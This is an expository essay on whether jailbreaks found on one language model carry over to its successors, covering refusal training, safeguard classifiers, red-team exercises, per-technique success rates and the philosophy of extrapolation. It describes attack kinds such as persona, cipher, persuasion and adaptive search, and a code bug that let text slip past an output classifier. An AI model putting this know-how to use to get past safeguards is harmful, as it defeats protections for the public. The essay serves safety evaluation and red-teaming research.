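# Whether jailbreaks found on one AI model transfer to its successors

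## Jailbreaks, model versions and what a successor inherits

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon or a computer intrusion. It may present the request through a persuasive story, an assumed persona or a cipher. Testers look for jailbreaks before and after a release, and developers bring out new models every few months, so a jailbreak often remains on record after the model it was found on has been replaced.

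Suppose a tester has jailbroken version N of an assistant, and version N+1 ships next week. The finding could be a reason to hold back the release, or it could apply only to a product that is about to be replaced. The *source model* is the model on which the tester found the failure, and a *successor* is a later model from the same developer and product line. Some successors are the old model with different software around it, while others share little more than a brand name with it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly how developers build an assistant and at which step it learns to refuse.

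### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining. The developer starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are random, and adjusts them until the network predicts text well across a very large corpus. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, describe this as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as the pretraining material for Gemini 3 Pro. A *pretraining run* is this whole process, from random weights to a final saved copy. Any saved copy of the weights is a *checkpoint*, and the final one from pretraining is the *base model*.

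The weights a pretraining run produces depend on chance as well as data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses small research models for which a single number, the seed, sets both the random starting weights and the order of the training text. Two runs on identical text with different seeds end with different weights.

A base model continues text, and will continue a threat about as readily as a sonnet. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training. In the procedure that Chang and colleagues follow, the developer first fine-tunes the base model on example conversations, then trains it on pairs of responses to favour the better one. The fine-tuning stage includes safety data, some of it jailbreaks that other researchers had collected in the wild, so a model can be trained on known attacks. Commercial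 developers use similar kinds of data. Google, for example, lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model therefore learns to refuse late in training, when it already has most of its abilities, and developers can leave that step out. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use "helpful-only" models, which are trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, to write examples of harmful text. A jailbreak gets an ordinary assistant to behave somewhat like a helpful-only version of itself for one conversation, and seldom needs to give the model new knowledge or abilities.

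### The system around the model

The developer of a commercial chatbot places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credits the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt with better handling of harmful requests. For a tester, the same weights without those instructions are a slightly different target.

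Many developers also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs and can block them whatever the main model does. Sharma and colleagues describe two. The input classifier reads the user's whole message. The output classifier scores the reply as it is generated, one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Both are language models trained on examples that come from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so the developer can extend the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the assistant.

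The ordinary code that connects the model to its classifiers can fail too. During a large test of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received one report that appeared to show a broadly successful attack. The cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. If Anthropic had put a new model behind the same code, the leak would have remained, whereas correcting the code would have closed it without any change to the model.

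A red team is a group of people who deliberately look for such failures. For the test just mentioned, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, set them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that reliably works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. A red team may also be permanent staff. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes specialist teams that work outside the model's development group and report their high-level findings to it. This feedback makes it harder to forecast whether a jailbreak will transfer, because the developer may train the successor against it.

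A red-team finding applies to one checkpoint with particular layers of safeguards around it, and the report should identify both. Anthropic's card mentions snapshots from different points in training, and outside evaluators who received versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A successful attack on a helpful-only snapshot shows what the model can do but almost nothing about its refusals. If an attack succeeds on the finished product, every layer in its path failed at once, but the result doesn't show which layers would have stopped the attack on their own.

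### What a successor keeps

Successors differ in how much of this they take over. The table sets out the main relations, from the closest to the most distant.

| Relation to the source model | Kept | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new safeguards | Everything the model itself learned, refusal included | The system prompt, the classifiers or both |
| Same base model, new post-training | The pretraining run and the abilities it produced | Some or all of the refusal training, and possibly the safeguards |
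| Distillation from the source model | Habits that show in the source model's outputs | The weights |
| New pretraining run on similar data | Much of the corpus, and perhaps the post-training data and safeguards | The weights, including their random start |
| New pretraining run on different data | At most the post-training data and safeguards | The weights and the corpus |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, have identical weights but differ in which biology and cybersecurity tasks their safeguards block. Anthropic released them together, so neither is the other's successor, but a developer who tightens the classifiers on an existing model creates a successor that differs from the original in the same way. When Anthropic announced the previous pair in June 2026, it had tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable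 5 would score similarly because the underlying model was the same. This inference is sound for behaviour that comes from the weights, but it doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak gets through a classifier that only one of the products has.

A new model can also keep its predecessor's safeguards. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1, which it describes as a new model, with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. An attacker who had learned to evade those classifiers would face the same ones on Fable 5.1, but the model's own refusals might differ. Because safeguards and weights can change independently, a tester has to track both.

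When a successor shares its predecessor's base model but gets new post-training, what it inherits depends largely on where that training starts. A developer can go back to the base model and teach it to refuse from scratch, or continue training the finished assistant. In the second case, the new training builds on the old refusal training, including any gaps in it. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. That strongly suggests the two models share a base, but it doesn't show whether Google started from the base model or the finished assistant.

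Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model can inherit only what shows up in those outputs, such as the wording of a refusal or the sort of request that draws one. It is less obvious how a weakness would pass. If the older model sensibly refused plainly worded harmful requests, those refusals don't directly show how it behaves when the same request arrives in a cipher. The nearest thing to a documented case among leading models is GPT-6 Astra, which involves distillation only in part. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic training data but doesn't indicate how much they supplied. OpenAI adds that specialised internal models and third-party models also generate training examples, including some for safety. A successor may therefore pick up habits from models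 that the public has never used, or from another company's models.

GPT-6 Astra also belongs in the table's lower rows. OpenAI states that it is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which probably means it had its own pretraining run. It is hard to judge from outside how similar its training data was to that of earlier models, because OpenAI describes the data only coarsely. Its descriptions of the text used for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 are identical apart from the model's name, and both models were trained on more than ten trillion tokens. The latest material dates from February 2026 for GPT-5.5 and from August for GPT-6 Astra.

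Research models allow a cleaner comparison. Chang and colleagues give the same safety training to models pretrained on identical data with different seeds. They do this because a shared base model might affect which jailbreaks work, and it turns out to affect this considerably.

### Why the version number is a poor guide

Testers can't reliably tell from a product name whether a model was built from an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the ".5" probably marks a new pretraining run, although it suggests an update. Google, by contrast, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models based on Gemini 3 Pro, which is not itself derived from a prior model, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

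Anthropic does not make clear whether Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a pretrained base with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It introduces the 5.1 models as configurations of "a new large language model", the same phrase that opens the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). That phrase could describe a model with new final weights built on an old base. In the later card, Anthropic describes pretraining followed by post-training, but does not say whether the pretraining run was the one behind Fable 5.

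So much of this information is public largely as a by-product of European law. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent, especially for people with copyright or data-protection claims. In OpenAI's and Google's forms, the "model dependencies" field also contains the sentence a red team needs.

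The European Commission acknowledges that techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to define the boundaries of "a model", and it interprets the term broadly. Under its legal interpretation, which is not binding, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as further development of the same model. A version that keeps the old base but gets entirely new refusal training is therefore still the old model. For a tester, this grouping is better than the product name because it follows the pretraining run, but it doesn't account for post-training, when the model learned the refusals that the jailbreak defeats.

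### Predicting recurrence and predicting absence

Evaluators of version N+1 need different evidence to claim that a known jailbreak will work again than to claim that it is gone, even though these seem like opposite answers to the same question.

Predicting that a jailbreak will work on a successor requires a reason to think that whatever let it succeed is still in place. Shared weights are one such reason if the fault lay in the model, as is an unchanged classifier if the fault lay in the classifier. Once the successor exists, the prediction is simple to check in principle: a tester runs the old attack unchanged, which is called a *replay*, and a harmful answer confirms the prediction. This may take several attempts, since a model's output is usually partly random.

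A prediction that a weakness will be absent from the successor is harder to confirm than a prediction that it will persist. If the prediction means only that the exact old prompt will fail, replaying that prompt is the right test. But people usually mean that the weakness is gone and a modest rewording will not bring it back, which no list of failed attempts can establish. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the general point that a test can confirm that a model has some capability or behaviour but cannot prove that it lacks one, because a negative result may reflect the model's limits or the tester's. Their example is GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable supporting software. For jailbreaks, the tester can try a *fresh attack*, which means running the original search method again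 on the successor. If that fails too, the evidence for absence is stronger, and how much stronger depends on how hard the tester tried.

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how thorough the search was, which the statement doesn't specify.

A tester who learns that version N+1 comes from a new pretraining run has one less reason to expect the old prompt to work, but that is not evidence that it will fail. The new model may still be vulnerable to the same kind of attack worded differently, or to attacks that never worked on the old one. Wrongly predicting that a jailbreak will not recur is also the more serious mistake, because it can expose the public to a known kind of failure, while wrongly predicting that it will recur wastes some testing time.

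Developers do predict that later models will lack a dangerous capability. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google says that if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for such a capability, it can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the higher, critical level. Google calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer", and it tests again on a fixed schedule and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. This reasoning relies on a score that shows how far a model is below the critical level. A failed jailbreak gives no such measure, because a refusal does not show how small a change to the prompt would have produced an answer.

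## What counts as the same failure in a later model

A prediction that a jailbreak will recur, or that it is gone, depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. Suppose version N helps with a computer intrusion when the request arrives inside a particular story, and a tester then reports that this jailbreak "transferred" to version N+1. The tester could mean any of five things:

- The same prompt works. The exact text, story and request together, gets a harmful answer again.
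- The same template works. A template is the reusable part of a prompt, here the story, into which an attacker can put any request. It may still work with other requests even if the original one now fails.
- The same kind of technique works. Some persuasive story gets through, though not necessarily this one.
- The same internal cause is present. Whatever in version N let the story defeat its refusal training is also in version N+1, even if no known prompt sets it off.
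- The overall success rate is similar. Version N+1 gives way about as often as version N across a set of attacks, possibly to different ones.

If a prompt still works on a later model, its template and technique have each worked on that model at least once. Otherwise, whether one of the three works implies little about the other two. The prompt may also work for a different reason than it did on the earlier model.

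*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges rule the reply harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were about equally vulnerable to adaptive search, which keeps adjusting its prompts based on the model's replies and succeeded in 8.52% and 8.75% of attempts respectively. But a single persuasive message, sent with no feedback, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The contrast is sharper between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The success rate of adaptive search rose from 5.02% to 8.75%, while that of persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, about eighteen times as high. A tester who measured only adaptive search would have badly underestimated how much more vulnerable Fable 5.1 was to persuasion than Fable 5.

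In the research models of Chang and colleagues, the prompts that jailbreak a model depend mostly on its pretraining run, while its overall jailbreak rate also depends a good deal on the pretraining text. The choice of text accounts for 49% of the variation between models in overall rate, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%, all with wide margins of error. A successor pretrained from scratch on the same text could therefore be about as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor but vulnerable to noticeably different prompts.

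### Goodman's riddle

All five descriptions fit the evidence from version N, so that evidence can't determine which one to carry forward. The best-known form of this problem is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". In his example, every emerald examined before some time t is green. He defines *grue* to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. The emeralds examined before t are therefore both green and grue, so they support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the green hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue.

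The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why *grue* can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose *bleen* describes things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, *green* is the word whose definition needs a date, since it means "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so no rule about wording or logical form can pick out the predicates that are safe to use. Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*, meaning that people favour "green" because they have relied on it in far more past predictions. If two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one in better-entrenched terms overrides the other. If neither overrides the other, Goodman calls both "nonprojectible".

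Similarly, each success on version N fits all five descriptions of a jailbreak. It is a success for the prompt, the template and the technique, it is an effect of the internal cause, whatever that is, and it adds to the overall rate. Sending the same prompt a hundred more times yields a hundred more observations that fit all five. The descriptions lead to different predictions only about version N+1, for instance if the developer has trained it to refuse that story but no others. Entrenchment gives little guidance, because testers use all five descriptions and have had only a few years to see which ones predict well.

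A tester is in one respect worse off than Goodman's gem expert. Grue seems contrived because nothing happens to emeralds at time t. A model, however, usually does change between versions, and the changes may include training on the attack that the tester reported. The hypothesis "This prompt works until the developer trains against it" has a built-in cut-off, as grue does, but it is still a sensible hypothesis.

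Testers can still rule out some descriptions of the failure before the successor exists by varying the attack instead of repeating it. If the story template works with one request but fails with forty-nine others, it is not much of a weakness. If ten unrelated persuasive stories all work, the persuasive technique is a better description of the failure than any one story.

### Auditing the step to the next model

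Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, develops Goodman's riddle into a procedure for checking claims about AI systems. A *projection* extends an interpretation, prediction or explanation from specified observations to unobserved cases. *Projectibility* is whether that extension is warranted for a declared target and use. It is a property of a particular inference, not of a test, so "does this jailbreak transfer?" has no answer until someone specifies the successor and which of the five descriptions is meant. Reynolds classifies projections as supported, defeated or unresolved, and says that an unresolved projection is not evidence of anything.

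The audit compares the finding on the earlier model with the claim about the later one in five fields: the object tested, the rule that decides which cases count, the test conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period covered. Wherever the two differ, whoever makes the claim needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't undermine it. A shared product name doesn't count as such evidence.

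Persuasion worked on Fable 5 in 0.42% of attempts. Someone could have used that finding to predict a success rate below 1% on Fable 5.1.

| Field | Finding on Fable 5 | Prediction for Fable 5.1 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | A reason to think the new model refuses persuasive requests as well as the old one did |
| Population | Attempts on the study's harmful requests, with several attempts per request | Attempts on the same requests | A matched set, so that neither model gets an easier mix |
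| Conditions | One persuasive message, no feedback | The same | Confirmation that the tester built the messages in the same way |
| Outcome | At least four of five judges rule the reply harmful | The same | A check that the judges make errors equally often on both models' replies |
| Period | While Fable 5 was the current version | After Fable 5.1 replaces it | A test of the later version |

Before anyone attacked Fable 5.1, this projection was unresolved, mainly because of the object. The test then produced a rate of 7.63%, which contradicted it. The same Fable 5 results also suggested that adaptive search would do better than a single persuasive message. It did on Fable 5.1, but by only about one percentage point. The same set of observations can therefore lead to both a correct projection and a wrong one.

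Once testers have attacked the successor directly, they no longer need to project from the earlier model's results for the attacks they tried. Reynolds calls this *replacement* and often prefers it to a long chain of inference, but it has limits. In Reynolds's main example, a law firm tests an AI research tool on 400 of its own requests. The results support one narrow use and leave the claim about a later build unresolved, because the firm didn't test one.

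Many predictions about successors combine results from separate teams, which brings in Reynolds's *non-composition principle*:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

In words, good evidence for one step and good evidence for another do not add up to good evidence for taking both in turn. Suppose one team finds, with the safeguard classifiers switched off, that 60% of the jailbreaks that work on version N also work on version N+1. Another team finds that the classifier misses 10% of version N+1's harmful replies. It is natural to multiply the two and expect 6% of the old jailbreaks to get through the finished product. But the correct calculation is:

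P(gets through | worked on N) = P(N+1 breaks | worked on N) × P(classifier misses | N+1 breaks, worked on N)

The classifier team measured the share of harmful replies of every kind that the classifier missed, which is slightly different. If the jailbreaks that carry over are mostly ciphers, and the classifier misses half of the replies that ciphers produce, the answer is 30%.

Both teams' figures are accurate, and both concern version N+1. If the classifier team had tested another model's replies, comparing the five fields would have revealed the mismatch. Here the chain can fail even when the fields match, so only someone who knows that ciphers are hard for this classifier would notice the problem. Reynolds treats these as separate kinds of failure because they may need different remedies. A mismatch between fields requires new observations, in his account, while the cipher problem may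 only require reanalyzing existing data, if the teams kept their results for each type of attack.

### Measures of carry-over

The basic quantity is the *per-prompt success rate*, the share of a model's replies to one prompt that count as successes. Chang and colleagues estimate it from 20 replies per prompt. A tester must also decide whether to count success on a single try or on any of many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that these two measures can give very different results. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which the method that scored 89% had 392 replies per request to choose from and the method that scored 31% had one. If a developer measured version N on single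 tries and version N+1 on hundreds, the newer version would seem much less safe even if nothing had changed.

A model's *vulnerability profile* is the list of its success rates on every prompt. The correlation between two profiles shows whether the prompts that work relatively well on one model also do so on the other. Sampling noise lowers this correlation, so even two identical models would score below 1 with 20 replies per prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the observed correlation by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. They estimate a profile's reliability by comparing the model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones.

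A high correlation doesn't mean that the successor is as easy to break. If a developer halved the success rate of every prompt, the old and new profiles would still correlate perfectly, but the *carry-over rate* would be zero. This rate is the share of prompts reliably vulnerable on the source model that are also reliably vulnerable on the other model. Chang and colleagues call a prompt reliably vulnerable if it works at least nine times in ten, and after the halving no prompt could work more than half the time.

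A red team with time for only one attack may care most about *survival of the top-ranked attack*, meaning whether the template that works best on the source also works best on the successor. This measure is coarse and noisy. A template that drops narrowly to second place counts the same as one that stops working, and even among pairs of Chang and colleagues' models from the same pretraining run, only 67% shared a best template.

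Replays and fresh attacks can also give conflicting results. A successor trained on a list of reported jailbreaks could do very well when those jailbreaks are replayed but poorly against fresh attacks.

To measure a carry-over rate, a tester might run 1,000 prompts on a model and its successor and count how many reliably break each model.

| | Successor breaks | Successor refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
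| Source breaks | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Source refuses | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The carry-over rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The base rate, the share of all the prompts that break the successor, is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Dividing the carry-over rate by the base rate gives a *lift* of 4, so a prompt that broke the source is four times as likely to break the successor as a prompt picked at random from the set. If the successor had instead broken on 600 of the 1,000 prompts, including the same 120, the carry-over rate would still be 60%, but the lift would be 1. Knowing which prompts broke the source would then not help predict which ones break the successor. A team that replays only the 200 known jailbreaks can't tell these two cases apart. In the first case, it will also miss the 30 prompts that break the successor but not the source.

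In the table, the overall success rate falls from 20% to 15%, which is the net result of 80 weaknesses closing and 30 opening. Reynolds gives real figures for the same effect, from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's overall score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. The overall rate also depends on which prompts the tester chose. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a score on any test means little without knowing how demanding the items were. A 15% success rate is a much worse result if the attacks were crude than if they were the best available.

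### Why known jailbreaks do worse on retest

Jailbreaks get onto a tester's list because they worked, and some of them worked by luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are strong and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 900 are weak and succeed 10% of the time. A tester tries each prompt once. On average, 90 strong prompts and 90 weak ones succeed, which makes a list of 180 jailbreaks. If the tester runs the list again on the same model, about 81 of the strong prompts and 9 of the weak ones will work. The success rate drops from 100% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

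Of the 820 prompts that failed at first, about 90 will succeed on a second try. A tester who believed the second run was on a new version would report that the developer had fixed 90 jailbreaks and introduced 90 others. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any comparison that selects cases using one noisy measurement and then measures them again.

A strict threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A prompt whose true success rate is 90% will reach 18 successes out of 20 only about two times in three, so it can easily qualify as reliable on one run and miss on the next. A carry-over rate should therefore be compared with the rate the source model gets when the tester reruns the same prompts on it, rather than with 100%.

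Another remedy is to choose the prompts using one set of replies and score them using another, so that lucky results in the first set can't inflate the score. Chang and colleagues do this when they pick out the tenth of prompts that work best on a model, using half of the model's replies to choose the prompts and the other half to score them. Reynolds describes the same method but cautions that the score is accurate for the prompts a noisy test selected, which may not be the ones that work best.

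### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The easiest way to score a jailbreak is to check whether the model refused. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes this as the main fault of earlier automated scoring, which often counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. This made jailbreaks look much more effective than human graders judged them to be. Jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable. If a model accepts a request in cipher and answers with garbled text, a refusal check would count that as a success even though the reply doesn't help the attacker.

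This mistake inflates transfer more than it inflates success on the source. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relevant formula. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, then a true success rate α will appear, on average, as:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rarer, the judge's errors make up a larger share of apparent successes. This affects measurements of transfer because old attacks usually succeed less often on a new model than on the one they were made for. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. If the true success rate is 30% on the source and 2% on the successor, the measured rates are 34% and 11.6%. The successor's measured rate is nearly six times its true rate, so it would seem to keep about a third of the source's weakness when it really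 keeps about a fifteenth. When Mitra (2026) stopped counting harmless replies as successes in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, the measured transfer between versions of Google's Gemma fell by a factor of 6 to 16.

A judge can also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. In a real instance they mention, judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful. If a developer changes how a successor declines requests, the measured success rate could change for the same reason.

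Better judges exist, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several and finds that switching between them can change the conclusion about whether a jailbreak works. All of them did worse on a dataset with no refusals, only the ambiguous replies that are hardest to classify.

Chang and colleagues count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, and their automated judge missed many refusals. The judge's labels gave an average success rate of 53%, but an audit of those labels lowered it to 28%. These errors matter less for the paper's main comparison, between models that share a pretraining run and models that don't. Two authors labelled 1,200 replies by hand, without seeing the judge's labels or which model had written each reply. In their labels, the prompts that worked still overlapped more between models from the same run than between models from different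 runs, though the difference was somewhat smaller than in the judge's labels.

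## When a finding about one system supports a prediction about another

However well a jailbreak has been measured on version N, predicting its effect on version N+1 requires *extrapolation*, the inference that what holds in a system someone has studied also holds in one that nobody has studied yet. Medicine and public policy have long relied on such inferences. Toxicologists feed a substance to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people, and governments try a welfare programme in one city before paying for it everywhere. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is one of the fullest attempts in the philosophy of science to explain what could justify these inferences.

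### Assuming that the finding carries over

The simplest policy, which Steel calls *simple induction*, is to assume that a causal relationship found in the studied system also holds in the target unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. A tester who follows this rule expects every jailbreak found on version N to work on version N+1 until someone points to a relevant change.

Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, finds the rule of simple induction odd because it is easiest to apply when one knows little about the systems. Someone who knows nothing about either system knows of no differences between them, and so has no reason to doubt that a finding about one holds for the other. The rule also stops applying once a difference is known. If a tester learns that the developer has retrained the model on stories, simple induction gives no estimate of whether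 story-based jailbreaks will transfer.

Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, thinks that Steel dismisses simple induction too quickly, because it can succeed when applied to the right relationship. Suppose that 15% of Americans, but nobody in Japan, have a gene that makes cilantro nauseating. Applying the average American effect to Japan would falsely predict that some people there will feel sick, whereas applying the generalization "cilantro nauseates people with the gene" would correctly predict that nobody will. As with Goodman's riddle, whether the induction succeeds depends largely on which description of the evidence one extends to new cases.

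Assuming that a new model will behave like its predecessor is riskier when the predecessor refused than when it was jailbroken, because missing a weakness is worse than predicting one that isn't there. For example, anyone who assumed that Claude Fable 5.1 would resist persuasion as well as Fable 5 did would have badly underestimated the newer model's vulnerability.

### Why being related is weak support

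Restricting simple induction to close relatives, say from one Claude model to the next but not from Claude to Gemini, may not make it reliable. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) shows that this restriction helps little in toxicology. Rats and mice are both small rodents, yet tests for chemically induced cancers give the same result in both species for only 70% of substances. The figure drops to 51% for cancers at a specific site in the body.

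LaFollette and Shanks use the term "modeller's phylogenetic fallacy" for inferring from common descent that two species share the mechanism behind a response. A shared function doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. Humans, rats, pigs and cats can all get rid of phenol, a toxic compound, by attaching something to it that makes it dissolve in water. Humans process about 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, while rats use the two almost equally. Pigs are poor at the sulphate reaction, and cats are poor at the glucuronic acid reaction. Two AI assistants could likewise refuse to write malware through different internal mechanisms, and an attack that defeats one mechanism might not affect the other.

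Having many parts in common is also not enough to support a prediction from one system to another. LaFollette and Shanks imagine one system with mechanisms a, b, c, d and e, and another with a, b, c, x and y. If a stimulus that acts on a, b and c produces a response in the first system, it should produce the same response in the second only if a, b and c work independently of everything else. Two assistants built on the same base model share a great deal, but post-training is meant to change what those shared parts do, so a tester can't assume they work independently.

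A track record of jailbreaks surviving into a model's next version is informative only if it includes the jailbreaks that disappeared. The same problem arises in animal testing, which defenders sometimes say works in practice, whatever the reason. The philosopher Ronald Giere observed that all of the roughly thirty agents definitely known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks answer with a test of 20 chemicals that probably do *not* cause cancer in humans, 19 of which caused it in rats. A test that nearly always comes out positive will catch nearly every real case, just as someone who predicts that every jailbreak will survive will never miss one that does.

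The cases in the track record must also resemble the new case. If most of Giere's thirty agents had belonged to one chemical family, the agreement between rats and humans would have shown little about other chemicals. Similarly, a track record of persona attacks may show little about cipher attacks.

### The extrapolator's circle

Relatedness isn't enough, because related systems may still work differently in the respects that matter. It is hard to see how a researcher could establish that they work alike. Researchers study a source system because they cannot fully study the target. But to know that the source is a good guide, they seem to need to know how the target produces the behaviour in question, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the source. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

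LaFollette and Shanks had already used a version of this argument against animal experiments. They say that a result in animals supports a prediction about humans only if there are no causally relevant differences between the two. They argue that researchers could be confident of this only after running the human tests that the animal experiments were supposed to replace.

Steel considers that requirement too strict. Two populations can differ in ways that change the size of an effect without changing its direction, so a claim such as "this substance raises the risk of cancer" can be true of both even when a precise estimate from one is wrong for the other. Weinberger accepts this but argues that it does little to explain how anyone can learn about a target that differs causally from the source. If a cause raises the probability of its effect by 30 percentage points in the studied population,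 claiming that it raises the probability at all in the target requires a reason to think that the differences don't reduce the increase by 30 points or more. Predicting only that a jailbreak will have some effect on a successor is safer than predicting its success rate, but it still requires a rough idea of how much the successor has changed.

### Comparing only the stages that might differ

Steel proposes *comparative process tracing* as a way out of the circle. The researcher first works out the chain of steps by which the cause produces its effect in the source. The researcher then uses what is known about related systems to identify the steps where source and target are likely to differ significantly, and compares the two only at those steps.

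His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice. Exposure goes with higher rates of cancer in humans too, but this was only a correlation, and nobody could ethically run a trial to find out whether the poison was responsible. Toxicologists therefore had two rodents with opposite results and needed to know which one people resemble. They compared the route from poison to tumour in stages:

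1. **Conversion.** The body turns the most common aflatoxin into another compound. Mice, rats and humans all produce the same one, and mice produce it fastest.
2. **Detoxification.** Mice then neutralise this compound extremely well. Rats and humans do not.
3. **Binding to DNA.** In the liver cells of living rats, the compound attaches to DNA wherever the base guanine occurs, forming complexes called DNA adducts.
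4. **Mutation.** Those cells show unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair has become an adenine–thymine pair. The same mutation appears in human cells in the laboratory. In rats exposed to aflatoxin it also appears in activated oncogenes, genes that can drive cancer, and unexposed rats don't have it there.

The toxicologists had looked most closely at metabolism, because the way a body processes a compound often determines whether the compound causes cancer. The mouse turned out to differ there, so the rat was the better guide, although nobody had followed the whole process in a living person.

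Comparing two systems at a late stage in the causal chain can make several earlier comparisons unnecessary. If conversion and detoxification can lead to cancer only through DNA damage, then differences in those early stages matter only if they change the amount of damage. Trott adds that such a comparison may even put a limit on the size of the effect. Human cells formed more DNA adducts than rat cells, which suggests that the rat results understate the danger to people. But Trott also points out that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, so the setting might explain the difference.

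### Does this escape the circle?

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue that comparing mechanisms does not solve this problem. Researchers had to study human material to show that humans resemble rats at the relevant stages of the mechanism, and Howick and colleagues argue that this made the rat studies redundant.

This seems too strong. Howick and colleagues note that the human evidence on detoxification came from blood samples in a laboratory, not clinical outcomes. They present this as a weakness, but it is also why the rats were still needed. The human samples could show that people neutralise the poison poorly, but not that the remaining poison goes on to cause tumours, which the rats did show.

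Weinberger's objection is harder to answer. Comparative process tracing requires the researcher to assume that source and target are alike at every stage nobody compares, which is just simple induction applied to smaller pieces. With that assumption, escaping the circle is easy. Steel's method reduces what the researcher must assume and directs attention to the places where an assumption is most likely to fail, but it can't remove the need to assume something.

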